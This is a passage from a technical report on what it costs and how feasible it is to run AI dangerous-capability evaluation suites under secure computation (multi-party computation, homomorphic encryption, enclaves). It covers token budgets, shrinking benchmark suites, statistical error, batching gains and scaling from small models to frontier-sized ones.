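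Published counts suggest that output makes up more than the 5 percent of tokens that the reference suites assume. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives figures for MLE-bench, an OpenAI test made up of 75 machine-learning competitions. One pass with o1-preview used 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens, or about 1.7 million in and 200,000 out per competition. Output was 10.5 percent of the total. The model writes long hidden reasoning that normally does not return as input at the next step, which probably raises output's share.

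The table shows how the results change with the generated share, still assuming one token of new input for each generated token.

| Generated share of all tokens | Agent suite: generated | Agent suite: newly processed | Long-run suite: generated | Long-run suite: newly processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 million | 50 million | 220 million | 440 million |
| 2% | 50 million | 100 million | 440 million | 880 million |
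| 5% (assumed) | 125 million | 250 million | 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion |
| 10% | 250 million | 500 million | 2.2 billion | 4.4 billion |

The tenfold range makes the cost of a cryptographic run uncertain by nearly the same factor. An evaluator can narrow the range by running a few public tasks in clear text and logging how many tokens are new.

Token budgets are also upper limits. A run ends early when the agent succeeds or submits a final answer, so the actual total may be much lower, and AISI's spending suggests that it often is. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Under the assumptions above, such a run would have 2.5 million new input tokens and 2.5 million generated tokens. These would cost $225 at Claude Opus 4.1's list price of $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million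 output tokens, before any charge for re-reading. Cheaper models explain part of the gap, but many runs probably used far fewer new tokens than the long-run suite allows. Early stopping saves the fewest tokens on a model that fails often, because an agent that keeps trying may use its whole budget.

### Why evaluators use such large budgets

Evaluators used to set low token limits because extra tokens rarely changed the result. Older models lost track of what they had done or could not recover from mistakes, so they stopped making progress early. AISI and Irregular found that this had changed by November 2025. Each gave models from that month and earlier unusually large budgets for a selection of private cyber tasks. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, while AISI allowed 50 million tokens and used a tool that condensed the agent's history as it grew.

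The models solved about another 8 percent of AISI's tasks when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the budget, and newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. AISI warns that its samples were too small to determine the true success rates precisely, and that the design of the agent software may explain part of the gain.

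AISI's *More compute, more capability* extended the experiment to other fields. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software engineering benchmarks by about 25 percent, but on a set of health questions, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack. Cyber and AI research tasks fit this description much better than questions about laboratory work, whose answers an agent cannot test from a computer.

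The token budget affects results enough to change a safety decision. AISI measures a task's length by how long a human expert would need to complete it. It then estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For one recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. No model completed "The Last Ones", a cyber range that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

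If an evaluator could afford only the agent suite under a secure technique, the scores would be lower bounds on what the model can do. Success within 2.5 million tokens shows that the model can do the task, but a model that fails might only have run out of tokens. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, underestimating a model is more harmful than overestimating it, because it makes the model look safer than it is.

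To avoid paying for useless tokens, AISI suggests plotting cost per success (the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes) against the token budget. Cost per success is high when the budget is very small, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to agents that are hopelessly stuck. The budget at the lowest point gives the most successes for the money, but an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do may have to exceed it.

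### Why suites grow as models improve

Agents need more tokens for longer tasks. AISI compared 78 of its own cyber tasks with 211 software tasks from METR, using the successful run that used the fewest tokens for each. Work that takes a person a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. These are rough orders of magnitude, and they rise faster than AISI's fitted curve, in which tokens grow with human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0.

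To find the limit of a model's abilities, an evaluator needs tasks near that limit, which is rising quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon on its cyber tasks was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing about 5.9-fold a year. With the fitted exponents, tokens per task would have to grow 3.5- to 5.9-fold a year to keep up. AISI measured that doubling time with the 2.5-million-token limit, and the trend over the past year is about 60 percent steeper with a 50-million-token limit.

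Newer models also use fewer tokens on tasks that older ones could already do. On SRE-Bench, GPT-6 Astra solved more tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol with about a quarter of the output. That lowers the cost of an existing test, but developers soon replace tests that have become too easy. OpenAI has retired two cyber benchmarks for this reason, and Astra already scores 100 percent on ExploitBench. One of Anthropic's models completed all six of AISI's longest narrow tasks on every attempt, even with the 2.5-million-token limit. SecureBio had two agent benchmarks when it tested GPT-5.5. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* adds a third, in which the agent rebuilds a published biology AI tool from the scientific paper.

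### What evaluations cost in clear text

Run in clear text, the question suite would cost about $3,900 at Claude Opus 4.1's list price and about $21 at the price of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small, older Google model.

For agents, past spending is a better guide than list prices, because much of the input is cached and billed at a discount. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project that compares agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, an average of $1.84 each. At that rate, the 1,000 runs in the agent suite would cost about $1,800. At AISI's average of $10 each, the 400 long tasks in the long-run suite would cost $4,000. The 20 cyber-range attempts would bring the total to $4,400 if each cost twice as much as a long task. If every run cost as much as AISI's most expensive one, the long-run suite would cost about $26,000.

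Tests that involve training models cost more. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts one pass of MLE-bench at about $5,500, roughly half of it for the GPUs the agent uses to train its models. PaperBench, in which agents reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500, including $1,320 for grading.

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score is falling, but recent models use more tokens to complete a benchmark. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) estimate that this cost falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Cottier, in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, gives a range of 9 to 900. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate is lower partly because they price the whole benchmark, which includes the additional tokens.

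Falling prices help evaluators little, because they have to test the newest model rather than the cheapest one that matches last year's score. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rises 3- to 18-fold each year. Cottier expects thorough and timely evaluation to cost perhaps millions of dollars a year. Falling prices matter more for misuse, since an ability that costs thousands of dollars to demonstrate today may soon be cheap for anyone to use.

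### How far a suite can shrink

If each token is expensive, an evaluator will want to drop as many items as possible. Research on benchmark design suggests that this can work for written questions. HELM, a large collection of language-model tests from Stanford, ranked models in nearly the same order with 100 to 200 times less computing. Another project replaced the 14,000 questions of a general-knowledge test with 100 carefully chosen ones, with an error of about 2 percent. This works because many questions separate the same models in the same way.

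Agent benchmarks shrink much less because each run is long and partly random, so a few runs carry less information. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports savings of 2 to 3.5 times from a method that keeps only tasks that earlier agents solved 30 to 70 percent of the time. The method is also a poor fit for dangerous capabilities because it discards tasks that no earlier agent could solve, and a success on one of those may be the evaluation's most important result.

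Some researchers nevertheless cut the number of tasks much further. CyberGym is a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which agents craft inputs that trigger known software flaws. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) used only ten of them, a subset that CyberGym's makers recommend, because repeated runs were expensive. The ten were chosen to include both tasks that frontier agents usually solve and tasks they rarely solve. They are useful for comparing agents, but a score of 50 percent on them does not mean that an agent can solve half of CyberGym.

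An evaluator can also reserve secure computation for its private tasks. The developer already knows the public benchmarks, so the evaluator can run those in clear text through the ordinary API. The developer could still have trained on the public benchmarks or could substitute a different model when they are run, and the evaluator would have to use the private tasks to detect this.

### Rankings and danger thresholds

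Most research on smaller benchmarks tests whether models stay in the same order, which is easier than determining whether one model has crossed a threshold. If a subset is slightly too easy, every model's score rises, which may leave the order unchanged but can still push a model over a fixed threshold.

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) shows that a subset of tasks can preserve rankings without preserving scores. A 40-task subset ranked 24 entries almost exactly as the full benchmark did (Kendall's tau of 0.95), using only 17 percent of the runs. But its scores differed from the full results by 2.3 points on average and by as much as 9.8. An evaluator relying on the subset could have reached the wrong decision about some entries that were 5 points from a threshold.

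The standard error gives the typical size of the error from testing a random sample of items. For a model that solves a share p of all possible items, with one attempt at each of n items,

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

The table gives the result for a model that solves half of them.

| Items | Standard error | Range that would contain 95% of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | 36–64% |
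| 200 | 3.5 points | 43–57% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 47–53% |

An evaluator needs four times as many items to halve the standard error, and some current tests have few items. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) runs the 39 challenges of the hacking benchmark Cybench three times each. Running each challenge only once would give a standard error of 8 points.

How many items a decision needs depends on how close the model is to the threshold. If the evaluator wants the gap to be at least two standard errors, then

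items needed ≈ 4 × p × (1 − p) ÷ gap².

GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8 percent on the VCT, far above OpenAI's threshold of 31 percent, and about 16 questions would have been enough to show that it exceeded the threshold. On the 108 open-ended protocol questions, it scored 45.4 percent after OpenAI counted refusals as correct, against a threshold of 54 percent. By the formula, a gap that size requires about 133 questions, more than the test contains. The 54 percent threshold is also uncertain, since OpenAI based it on the answers of 19 scientists.

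A sensible procedure would run the suite in stages, starting with a random sample of questions and stopping if the score is far from the threshold. The evaluator has to set the stopping rules beforehand and make them account for the repeated checks, or the evaluation will stop too often because of a chance result.

For the same number of runs, adding new tasks reduces the standard error more than repeating old ones. Suppose that half the variation in results comes from differences between tasks and half from luck in individual attempts. For a model that scores 50 percent, 200 tasks with 5 attempts each give a standard error of 2.7 points, while 1,000 tasks with one attempt each give 1.6. SecureBio reports GPT-5.5's VCT score as 52.0 percent plus or minus 0.3, but a test of 322 questions has a sampling error of about 2.8 points. The 0.3 presumably covers only the variation between repeats.

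Similar items also add less information. SRE-Bench's 262 programs all derive from 19 originals, so its effective sample size is probably much smaller than 262.

Repeats still matter for finding out whether a model can ever do something. If an agent fails all 10 attempts at a cyber range, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If it fails 5 out of 5, the upper limit is 45 percent. An attacker who can try many times needs only one success, so cutting repeats on the cyber ranges is a bad way to save tokens.

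Adding more items to a suite cannot correct for faulty ones. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) found inconsistent materials in 338 of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, or 22.4 percent. Checking the tasks before a secure run costs relatively little, and dropping the faulty ones makes the run cheaper and the score more meaningful.

### Answers of a single token

If the model answers multiple-choice questions with one letter instead of 2,000 tokens of reasoning, the question suite's output falls from 50 million tokens to 25,000. Input stays at 12.5 million, so the total falls from 62.5 million to about a fifth of that. An evaluator who receives the model's scores for every option can also skip the repeats, because the scores show how often the model would choose each letter. One pass over 5,000 questions then takes about 2.5 million tokens, a twenty-fifth of the original total.

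The saving is especially large for homomorphic encryption, where generating a token took about 70 times as much GPU time as reading one.

But few current questions suit this format. Of OpenAI's 646 biology questions, only the 60 with four options have a one-letter answer. The 322 VCT questions would need a yes or no for each statement, which is still short. The other 264 require written answers, and OpenAI changed 108 of them from multiple choice to open questions to make them harder and more realistic.

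One-token answers may also understate what a reasoning model can do, because such a model normally works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports results as curves over different levels of reasoning effort instead of single scores. A one-token test allows less reasoning than the lowest level on those curves. Newer models may lose less from answering without written reasoning. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra this way on mathematics problems and found it much better at reasoning within a single pass than GPT-5.6 Sol, though AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

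An evaluator could measure the gap by giving the model public questions in both formats in clear text. But a correction based on public questions might not hold for the secret ones, especially if they need more steps of reasoning. One-token answers are safest as a first screen. If the model scores above the danger threshold without reasoning, the evaluator can skip the longer run. A model that scores below it might still cross the threshold with reasoning, so the evaluator then has to run the test with full answers.

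## Does batching make the cryptographic options affordable?

An evaluator who needs full answers can still run the whole suite at once, and the optimistic case for cryptography depends on this. For written questions, latency hardly matters if thousands of answers are in progress at the same time, so the evaluator needs to consider only throughput, which large batches increase. Latency still matters for long agent runs, because a model has to generate the tokens of each run in order.

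### How much batching gains

The best evidence that batching could make the cryptographic options affordable comes from Huang and colleagues, who ran BERT-Base on one input at a time and then on 128 together. On the fast wide-area link, the larger batch increased throughput 51-fold with share conversion. With function secret sharing, it increased throughput 25-fold for the online phase alone and 6.4-fold with the offline work included.

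In their timings with share conversion, one input took 183 seconds, and a batch of 128 took about 457 seconds at the published rate of 0.28 inputs per second. Batching therefore let the parties process 128 times as many inputs in about two and a half times the time.

The fast local network has the same bandwidth as the fast wide-area link, but a round trip takes 0.02 milliseconds instead of 70. One input took 5.3 seconds on the local network and 183 seconds on the wide-area link, so about 178 of those 183 seconds were spent waiting for messages to cross the distance. The difference for the batch of 128 was about the same, at 173 seconds, because the messages for all 128 inputs travel together. Batching therefore cuts the wait per input from 178 seconds to 1.4.

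Batching does not reduce the rest of the time per input, because each input needs its own arithmetic and network traffic. Together these take about 2.2 seconds per input on the fast link, so even an unlimited batch would raise throughput only from 0.28 to 0.45 inputs per second.

Batching gains less on slower networks, where sending data takes up more of the time. The table shows the gain on each network, calculated as the published time for one input multiplied by the published throughput at a batch of 128.

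| Network | Share conversion, offline work included | Function secret sharing, offline work included | Function secret sharing, online only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow wide-area | 4× | 0.9× | 3× |
| Medium wide-area | 26× | 2.3× | 15× |
| Fast wide-area | 51× | 6.4× | 25× |
| Typical local | 1.5× | 1.0× | 1.2× |
| Fast local | 2.4× | 1.1× | 1.2× |

Function secret sharing gains least from batching because each key works only once. A batch of 128 inputs therefore needs 128 full sets of keys. With Sigma, these total about 2.4 terabytes, which would take more than nine hours to send over the slow link.

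Batching also reduces cost less than it reduces time, because it lowers machine rental but not the network charge for each input. It reduces the energy processors waste while waiting, though Huang and colleagues found that up to nearly half the energy was still wasted for the smallest models at a batch size of 128.

Packed secret sharing reduces the traffic itself by putting several secret numbers into one share, so that one message replaces several. The simplest version packs numbers from different inputs, which suits an evaluator with thousands of questions. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead packs numbers within one input. On image-recognition networks, this cut total traffic by a factor of up to 6.8 and running time by a factor of up to 1.8 compared with an earlier multi-party system.

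However, the method needs at least five parties to pack two numbers into each share and keep them secret from any one party. The evaluator and the developer would have to recruit three outsiders and trust that no two of the five would pool their shares.

### Packing inputs under homomorphic encryption

FHE sends few messages, so batching saves almost no time waiting for them. Huang and colleagues ran FHE on one input at a time because a single input already filled most of the GPU's memory. Newer systems have the same problem. Fan and colleagues needed 59 gibibytes for one prompt in Themis, so a second would not fit on an 80-gigabyte H100.

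Several inputs can share a ciphertext if one input would leave slots empty. MOAI (Zhang et al.) interleaves them. For example, it would pack the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (7, 8, 9) as (1, 7, 2, 8, 3, 9). Rotating the ciphertext by two slots then shifts both inputs by one place, to (2, 8, 3, 9, 1, 7). If the inputs were packed one after the other, the same shift would take two rotations.

MOAI stores one number per token in each ciphertext. A 128-token input fills 128 of a ciphertext's 32,768 slots, so 256 inputs fit in one batch. MOAI averages 141 seconds per input, so the first results from a full batch arrive after about ten hours.

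Packing several inputs together doesn't help if one input already fills the slots. The 128-token prompt for Llama-3-8B fills all 16 of its ciphertexts, and a second prompt would need 16 more. Even with a full batch, MOAI is far slower on BERT-Base than TurboFHE, which uses a packing designed for single inputs.

Decoding has more room for improvement, since one token's vector fills only an eighth of a ciphertext. If eight runs could share each bootstrapping, the time per run for one layer in Cachemir, the system for encrypted text generation, would fall from 3.02 seconds to about 1.5. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the rest of the work for each run would take no longer than it does now, although Cachemir currently uses the spare slots to speed up matrix multiplication.

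Yu and colleagues, who built Cachemir, also point out that packing several runs together works poorly when the texts differ in length, and agent transcripts vary a great deal. Each run also needs its own encrypted cache. At 17 gigabytes per 1,024 tokens, the caches for eight transcripts of only that length would take up 136 gigabytes. For now, an evaluator who wants more throughput from FHE has to give each run its own GPU, which finishes the suite sooner but does not reduce the total GPU time.

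### The wait for each token

Neither larger batches nor more machines lower the longest-run floor. Under MPC over a long distance, most of that floor is waiting.

Huang and colleagues do not list the number of round trips in a BERT-Base pass, but it can be inferred from their latencies:

round trips ≈ (183 − 5.3) seconds ÷ 0.07 seconds ≈ 2,500.

The two networks with a bandwidth of 1 gigabyte per second give the same result. For function secret sharing, the online times of 33 and 1.3 seconds imply about 450 round trips.

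BERT-Base does not generate text, but a decoding step passes through the same kinds of layers in the same order. The number of round trips depends mainly on the number of layers, not tokens, so the wait for one token should be close to the wait for 128. For a model with BERT-Base's 12 layers, share conversion would then need about 178 seconds per generated token.

At that rate, a 2,000-token answer takes about 4 days. A cyber range attempt that generates 5 million tokens takes about 28 years, no matter how many machines the evaluator buys. Function secret sharing would reduce this to 5 years if the keys are always ready.

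The table applies the same calculation to each option. The token counts are the generated tokens in the longest run of each reference suite.

| Option | Time per generated token | Question suite: 2,000 tokens | Agent suite: 125,000 tokens | Long-run suite: 5 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 8B model | about 6 ms | 12 seconds | 13 minutes | 8 hours |
| Share conversion, 70 ms apart, waiting only | 178 s | 4 days | 8 months | 28 years |
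| Function secret sharing, 70 ms apart, waiting only | 32 s | 18 hours | 46 days | 5 years |
| Share conversion, same building, waiting only | 0.05 s | 2 minutes | 2 hours | 3 days |
| FuseFSS, same building, 8B model, with computing | 4.8 s | 3 hours | 7 days | 9 months |
| FHE (Cachemir), 8B model | 97 s | 2 days | 5 months | 15 years |

The enclave row uses the simple formula for a decoding step plus 11 percent for overhead, so a real server would be slower. The three "waiting only" rows come from the 12-layer BERT-Base, and a deeper model would need more round trips. None of the times include the hours an agent spends waiting for its tools.

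### Both parties in one building

With both machines in one building, 2,500 round trips take only 0.05 seconds, so computation, rather than network delay, limits the speed. FuseFSS estimates 4.8 seconds per token for Llama-3-8B. At that rate, the longest cyber-range attempt would still take nine months, but agent runs would become manageable.

The difficulty is keeping the two parties independent. The evaluator and the developer are unlikely to collude, but someone else, such as the building's operator, may be able to access both machines. Each machine holds one share of the questions and one of the weights in ordinary memory, so anyone who copied the shares from both machines could recover the questions and the weights.

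The two sides could each guard their own cage. At the $50 an hour assumed earlier, two guards per side around the clock would cost about $34,000 a week. But if both sides will accept a guarded room, they could instead put an enclave in it, which would add only a few percent in computing overhead. MPC would still have one advantage, because a flaw in one side's chip would expose only that side's share.

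Putting the machines in two buildings in the same city might be a better compromise. With an assumed round trip of 1 millisecond, the wait per token would be about 2.5 seconds with share conversion and about 0.45 seconds with function secret sharing. Over the 5-million-token run, that adds up to 147 days and 26 days of waiting, respectively. Each side could keep its machine on its own premises, but the buildings would need a very fast private connection because the traffic would be as heavy as before.

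### Why more GPUs barely help homomorphic encryption

Cachemir's 97 seconds per token are for a text of only 512 tokens. ROSETTA, the faster system from Yu and colleagues, took 1.3 to 6.8 minutes per token on a GPU in tests that included contexts of up to 8,000 tokens. Even the shortest time, 78 seconds, is longer than the 46 to 65 seconds obtained by scaling Cachemir's figure. An agent's transcript can be many times longer than 8,000 tokens, so 15 years is probably too low for the longest run.

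*Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) timed a complete generation loop in which the server also chose each token under encryption. GPT-2 small took 544 seconds per generated token on one H100. When the client decrypted the scores and chose the tokens, the server's time fell by only 2.2 percent. The minimum time per token under FHE therefore comes almost entirely from computation, and a faster connection would not reduce it.

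Adding GPUs to a single run does not help much either. You et al. made one bootstrapping 1.63 times as fast by using eight H100s instead of one. On RTX 4090s, which have slower connections between them, using more than one GPU brings no benefit, according to their planner. Softmax and normalisation need several bootstrappings, which must run one after another.

Kanpak and Unat found the same problem when they decoded with nanoGPT, a smaller model. Using four GPUs shortened a step from 337 seconds to 292. Of that work, 258 seconds must run on one GPU, and Kanpak and Unat calculate that no number of GPUs could bring the step below about 291 seconds.

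### Protocols with fewer round trips

Moving from share conversion to function secret sharing cuts the round trips from about 2,500 to 450. Finishing 5 million tokens in a month over the 70-millisecond link would allow only 7 round trips per token. That is less than one for each of BERT-Base's 12 layers, while function secret sharing uses about 38 per layer. Each layer has several steps that depend on each other and require messages, so small improvements to existing protocols will not reach this target.

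### Guessing several tokens at once

Speculative decoding gets more tokens out of each secure pass. Li and colleagues found that a decoder layer took only 1.2 times as long for 8 tokens as for one, and 1.5 times as long for 16.

The gain depends on the acceptance rate *a*, the chance that the secret model accepts a guessed token. With long enough guesses,

reduction in decoding steps ≈ 1 ÷ (1 − a).

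Before any tuning, the rate was as low as 24 percent for one pair of models. Li and colleagues then trained the public model to imitate the secret one on harmless text, which raised the rates to between 52 and 84 percent. This took about a million tokens of the secret model's output, which would cost roughly $10 at ordinary API prices. The highest rates came from a small model in the same family as the secret one. A developer could supply such a model for an evaluation, but might hesitate to share a small imitation of an unreleased system.

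With the best measured speedup, 6.0 times, the 5-million-token run would still take almost 5 years under share conversion and about 10 months under function secret sharing. An agent run with 125,000 generated tokens would take about 8 days under function secret sharing, down from 46.

Speculative decoding would also make a suite run in large batches slower and more expensive, because it adds to the traffic that grows with the number of tokens, which is already the bottleneck. If the client guesses 8 tokens at a time and the secret model accepts each with 60 percent probability, stopping at the first rejection, each pass processes 9 tokens but yields only about 2.5 on average. This traffic is then about 3.6 times as high for each token kept. Speculative decoding is therefore best saved for the few runs that determine the finishing date.

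FHE could benefit from batching, since eight tokens' vectors fit into one ciphertext. Cachemir takes about as long per prompt token as per generated token, so it does not yet see this benefit.

### Many short attempts in place of one long one

The evaluator could also replace one attempt of 5 million generated tokens with 40 parallel attempts of 125,000 tokens each, which would cut the minimum time for share conversion from 28 years to 8 months.

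This works if a short attempt has some chance of success. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance, 40 independent attempts have a 55 percent chance of at least one success. But if the task cannot be done within the shorter budget, extra attempts don't help. In AISI's tests, completing "The Last Ones" took a budget of at least 30 million tokens, or about 1.5 million generated tokens if 5 percent are generated, as assumed. An evaluator would learn little from 40 short failures about what the model could do with a full budget.

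Splitting the task preserves more of the information. An evaluator could divide a cyber range into ten stages and start a separate run at each, giving the agent the passwords and access it would have gained by then. If the stages are equally long, the floor falls tenfold. If they are also independent, a model that completes each stage 90 percent of the time would complete the whole chain about 35 percent of the time. They may not be independent, because an agent that starts from a clean, correct position does not have to recover from its own earlier mistakes and cannot use anything it would have noticed along the way. The evaluator could check the method in clear text by comparing split and full runs of a public range.

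Some agents already divide their work among copies of themselves. For such an agent, the floor depends on the longest chain of dependent tokens, which may be much shorter than the total. A test that allows this would suit slow cryptography better, but it would measure a different set-up from an agent working alone.

### Which suites have enough runs to batch?

The long-run suite also has too few runs to fill a large batch. Huang and colleagues' batch held 128 inputs of 128 tokens each, or 16,384 tokens in all. A decoding step processes only one token per run, so matching their throughput would take about 16,000 simultaneous runs.

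Their results for share conversion on the fast wide-area link suggest a simple formula, if a decoding step for a given number of runs takes as long as a pass over the same number of tokens:

time per decoding step ≈ 181 seconds + 0.017 seconds × number of runs.

The formula leaves out the extra attention computation that long transcripts require. It gives the following speeds for one pair of GPUs and a model the size of BERT-Base.

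| Suite | Runs in progress | Time per step | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question suite | 25,000 | 606 s | 41 tokens/s |
| Agent suite | 1,000 | 198 s | 5 tokens/s |
| Long-run suite, all runs | 420 | 188 s | 2.2 tokens/s |
| Long-run suite, cyber ranges only | 20 | 181 s | 0.11 tokens/s |

Batching makes MPC practical only for the question suite, which has enough runs to share the waiting time and a floor of only 4 days with share conversion. One pair of GPUs would generate all the answers in about 14 days, and four pairs would need about a week. One-letter answers would remove most of the floor, since each needs only one generated token. FHE can also generate the answers in parallel, with a floor of about 2 days, but the evaluator would need 25,000 GPUs to reach it.

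For the agent suite, the argument holds only under favourable conditions. Share conversion between distant machines would take at least 8 months. Function secret sharing with successful guessing could cut the waiting to about a week, if the keys arrive in time. Placing the machines close together would also make the runs feasible. FHE would need at least 5 months, far too long for an evaluator with one week of access to a model.

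The long-run suite cannot rely on throughput. After its 400 ordinary tasks finished, the machines would spend years on the last 20 cyber-range attempts and sit idle for almost all of that time. Of the options in the table of floors, only an enclave would finish those attempts within a day.

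## Can small-model measurements be scaled to frontier models?

Almost all the cryptographic timings so far come from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Frontier developers rarely publish the size of their models, but the largest open models have hundreds of billions of parameters. The enclave benchmarks cover models of that size, so only MPC and FHE need extrapolation.

### What grows with model size

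Ordinary inference takes about two operations per token for each active parameter, or parameter the model uses for that token. The amount of computation therefore grows in proportion to active parameters, though prices may grow more slowly. Erdil cites 2024 prices of 20 cents per million tokens for Llama 3 8B and 90 cents for Llama 3 70B, which is 4.5 times the price for almost nine times the parameters.

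Under MPC, the parties do the same arithmetic on shares, but their traffic depends on how many intermediate numbers they have to mask. Each layer produces these numbers roughly in proportion to the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents one token. Leaving attention aside,

MPC traffic grows with layers × width × tokens.

Traffic grows in proportion to layers × width, so doubling the width doubles the traffic but quadruples the number of weights. Published figures follow this rule closely. Layers × width is 2.67 times as large for BERT-Large as for BERT-Base, and Ma and colleagues measured 2.67 times the traffic. For Llama2-13B and Llama2-7B, the predicted ratio is 1.56, which matches Sigma's measurements.

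Round trips grow with the number of layers, because each layer must wait for the one before it. The latencies that Huang and colleagues published for share conversion imply about 455 round trips for BERT-Tiny, which has 2 layers, and 2,500 for BERT-Base, which has 12. That is 5.6 times as many round trips for six times the layers. For function secret sharing, the ratio is 5.9. BERT-Base is also six times as wide as BERT-Tiny, so width seems to have almost no effect on the number of round trips.

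FHE work grows with the number of ciphertexts in each layer. At 32,768 numbers per ciphertext, 128 tokens fill 3 ciphertexts in BERT-Base and 16 in Llama-3-8B, so this part also scales with layers × width × tokens. Matrix multiplication adds work that grows with the number of parameters, because the server must multiply the ciphertexts by the weights.

Memory is much harder to predict. Huang and colleagues estimated that one BERT-Base layer needs 112 GB, and that moving data to and from main memory could make the model 30 times slower. Scaling the memory estimate by ciphertext count gives about 600 GB for one layer of Llama-3-8B, but Themis ran the whole model in about a tenth of that.

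### Predicting Llama-3-8B from BERT-Base

Llama-3-8B has 73 times as many parameters as BERT-Base, but its number of layers multiplied by its width is only 14.2 times as large. The table uses both ratios to predict Llama-3-8B's running time. The Llama timings in the MPC rows are for Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same dimensions.

| System | BERT-Base | Predicted from layers × width | Predicted from parameters | Measured |
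|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuseFSS (MPC), 32 tokens | 0.55 s | 7.8 s | 40 s | 7.7 s |
| FuseFSS (MPC), 64 tokens | 0.70 s | 9.9 s | 51 s | 10.6 s |
| TurboFHE, 1 H100 | 15.0 s | 213 s | 1,095 s | 94.5 s |
| TurboFHE, 1 A100 | 24.6 s | 350 s | 1,796 s | 157 s |
| Cerium (FHE), 1 A100 | 66 s | 940 s | 4,830 s | 584 s |

For MPC, layers × width predicts the time to within 7 percent, while the parameter count gives an estimate about five times too high. The close match is partly luck, because going from 32 to 64 tokens added 4.7 milliseconds per token for BERT-Base and 92 for Llama-3.1-8B, a ratio of 19.5 instead of the predicted 14.2. The layers × width estimate would therefore be about 1.4 times too low for large batches, where this added per-token time dominates. The parameter count clearly matters too, since the older LLaMA-7B has the same number of layers and the same width as Llama-3.1-8B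 but 16 percent fewer parameters, and its 64-token pass took 16 percent less time.

For FHE, layers × width predicts 2.3 times the time that You and colleagues measured on an H100. This comparison is imperfect because TurboFHE used THOR's method for BERT-Base and Sylph's newer one for Llama. THOR also spreads BERT-Base's input over four ciphertexts, although three would hold it. The Cerium row partly avoids the change of method because the same developers wrote both programs. There, the prediction is too high by a factor of 1.6. You and colleagues report Cerium's times per layer, so the totals in the table are those times multiplied by the number of layers. The comparison also assumes that the inputs are the same length.

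A prediction based on older software would have been much further off. Huang and colleagues estimated 149 seconds for BERT-Base with NEXUS. Scaling that up gives 2,100 seconds for Llama-3-8B, which is 22 times TurboFHE's time on an H100.

With current software, a reasonable error range is a factor of 1.5 for MPC and 2.5 for FHE. Both factors come from a test of prompt processing, which can't be used to check the estimates for decoding.

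### From 8 billion parameters to hundreds of billions

The rules can be applied to a much larger model, such as Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024. It has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, compared with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 for Llama-3-8B.

| Quantity | Grows with | Increase from 8B to 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Local arithmetic | Active parameters | 50× |
| MPC traffic | Layers × width | 16× |
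| MPC round trips | Layers | 4× |
| Random masks for the weights | Total parameters | 50× |
| FHE computing | Partly layers × width, partly parameters | about 40× |

The last figure comes from Themis. In a typical layer of Llama-3-8B, the large matrix multiplications and the activation function between them took 5.65 of 11.1 seconds. Quadrupling the width would make this part take about 16 times as long and the rest about 4 times as long, so the whole layer would take about 10 times as long. The larger model also has four times as many layers.

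MPC compute should increase 16 to 50 times, depending on how much of the work is matrix arithmetic at this width. A factor of 40 is a cautious central estimate for both techniques. Dividing and multiplying it by 2.5, the larger error, gives a range of 16 to 100. At a factor of 40, reading a token under FHE would take about 30 H100-seconds instead of 0.74, and generating one on an A100 would take over an hour instead of 97 seconds.

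The time spent waiting for messages grows less with model size, but it was already long for small models. Over a 70-millisecond link, the round trips for 126 layers would take about 31 minutes per generated token with share conversion and 5.5 minutes with function secret sharing. Within one building, they would add only about half a second.

These rules also imply that the overhead of MPC relative to clear text falls as a dense model grows, though many of the largest models are not dense. The overhead falls because clear-text compute grows in proportion to the parameter count, while MPC traffic grows more slowly.

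### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward network in a layer with many alternatives, called experts. For each token, a small routing network picks one or a few of them, so the model can have a trillion parameters while using only a few tens of billions per token. The 229- and 744-billion-parameter models in the enclave benchmarks are mixture-of-experts models, and they run in an enclave much as they do in clear text. However, the choice of expert could leak through a side channel because it affects which parts of memory the program reads.

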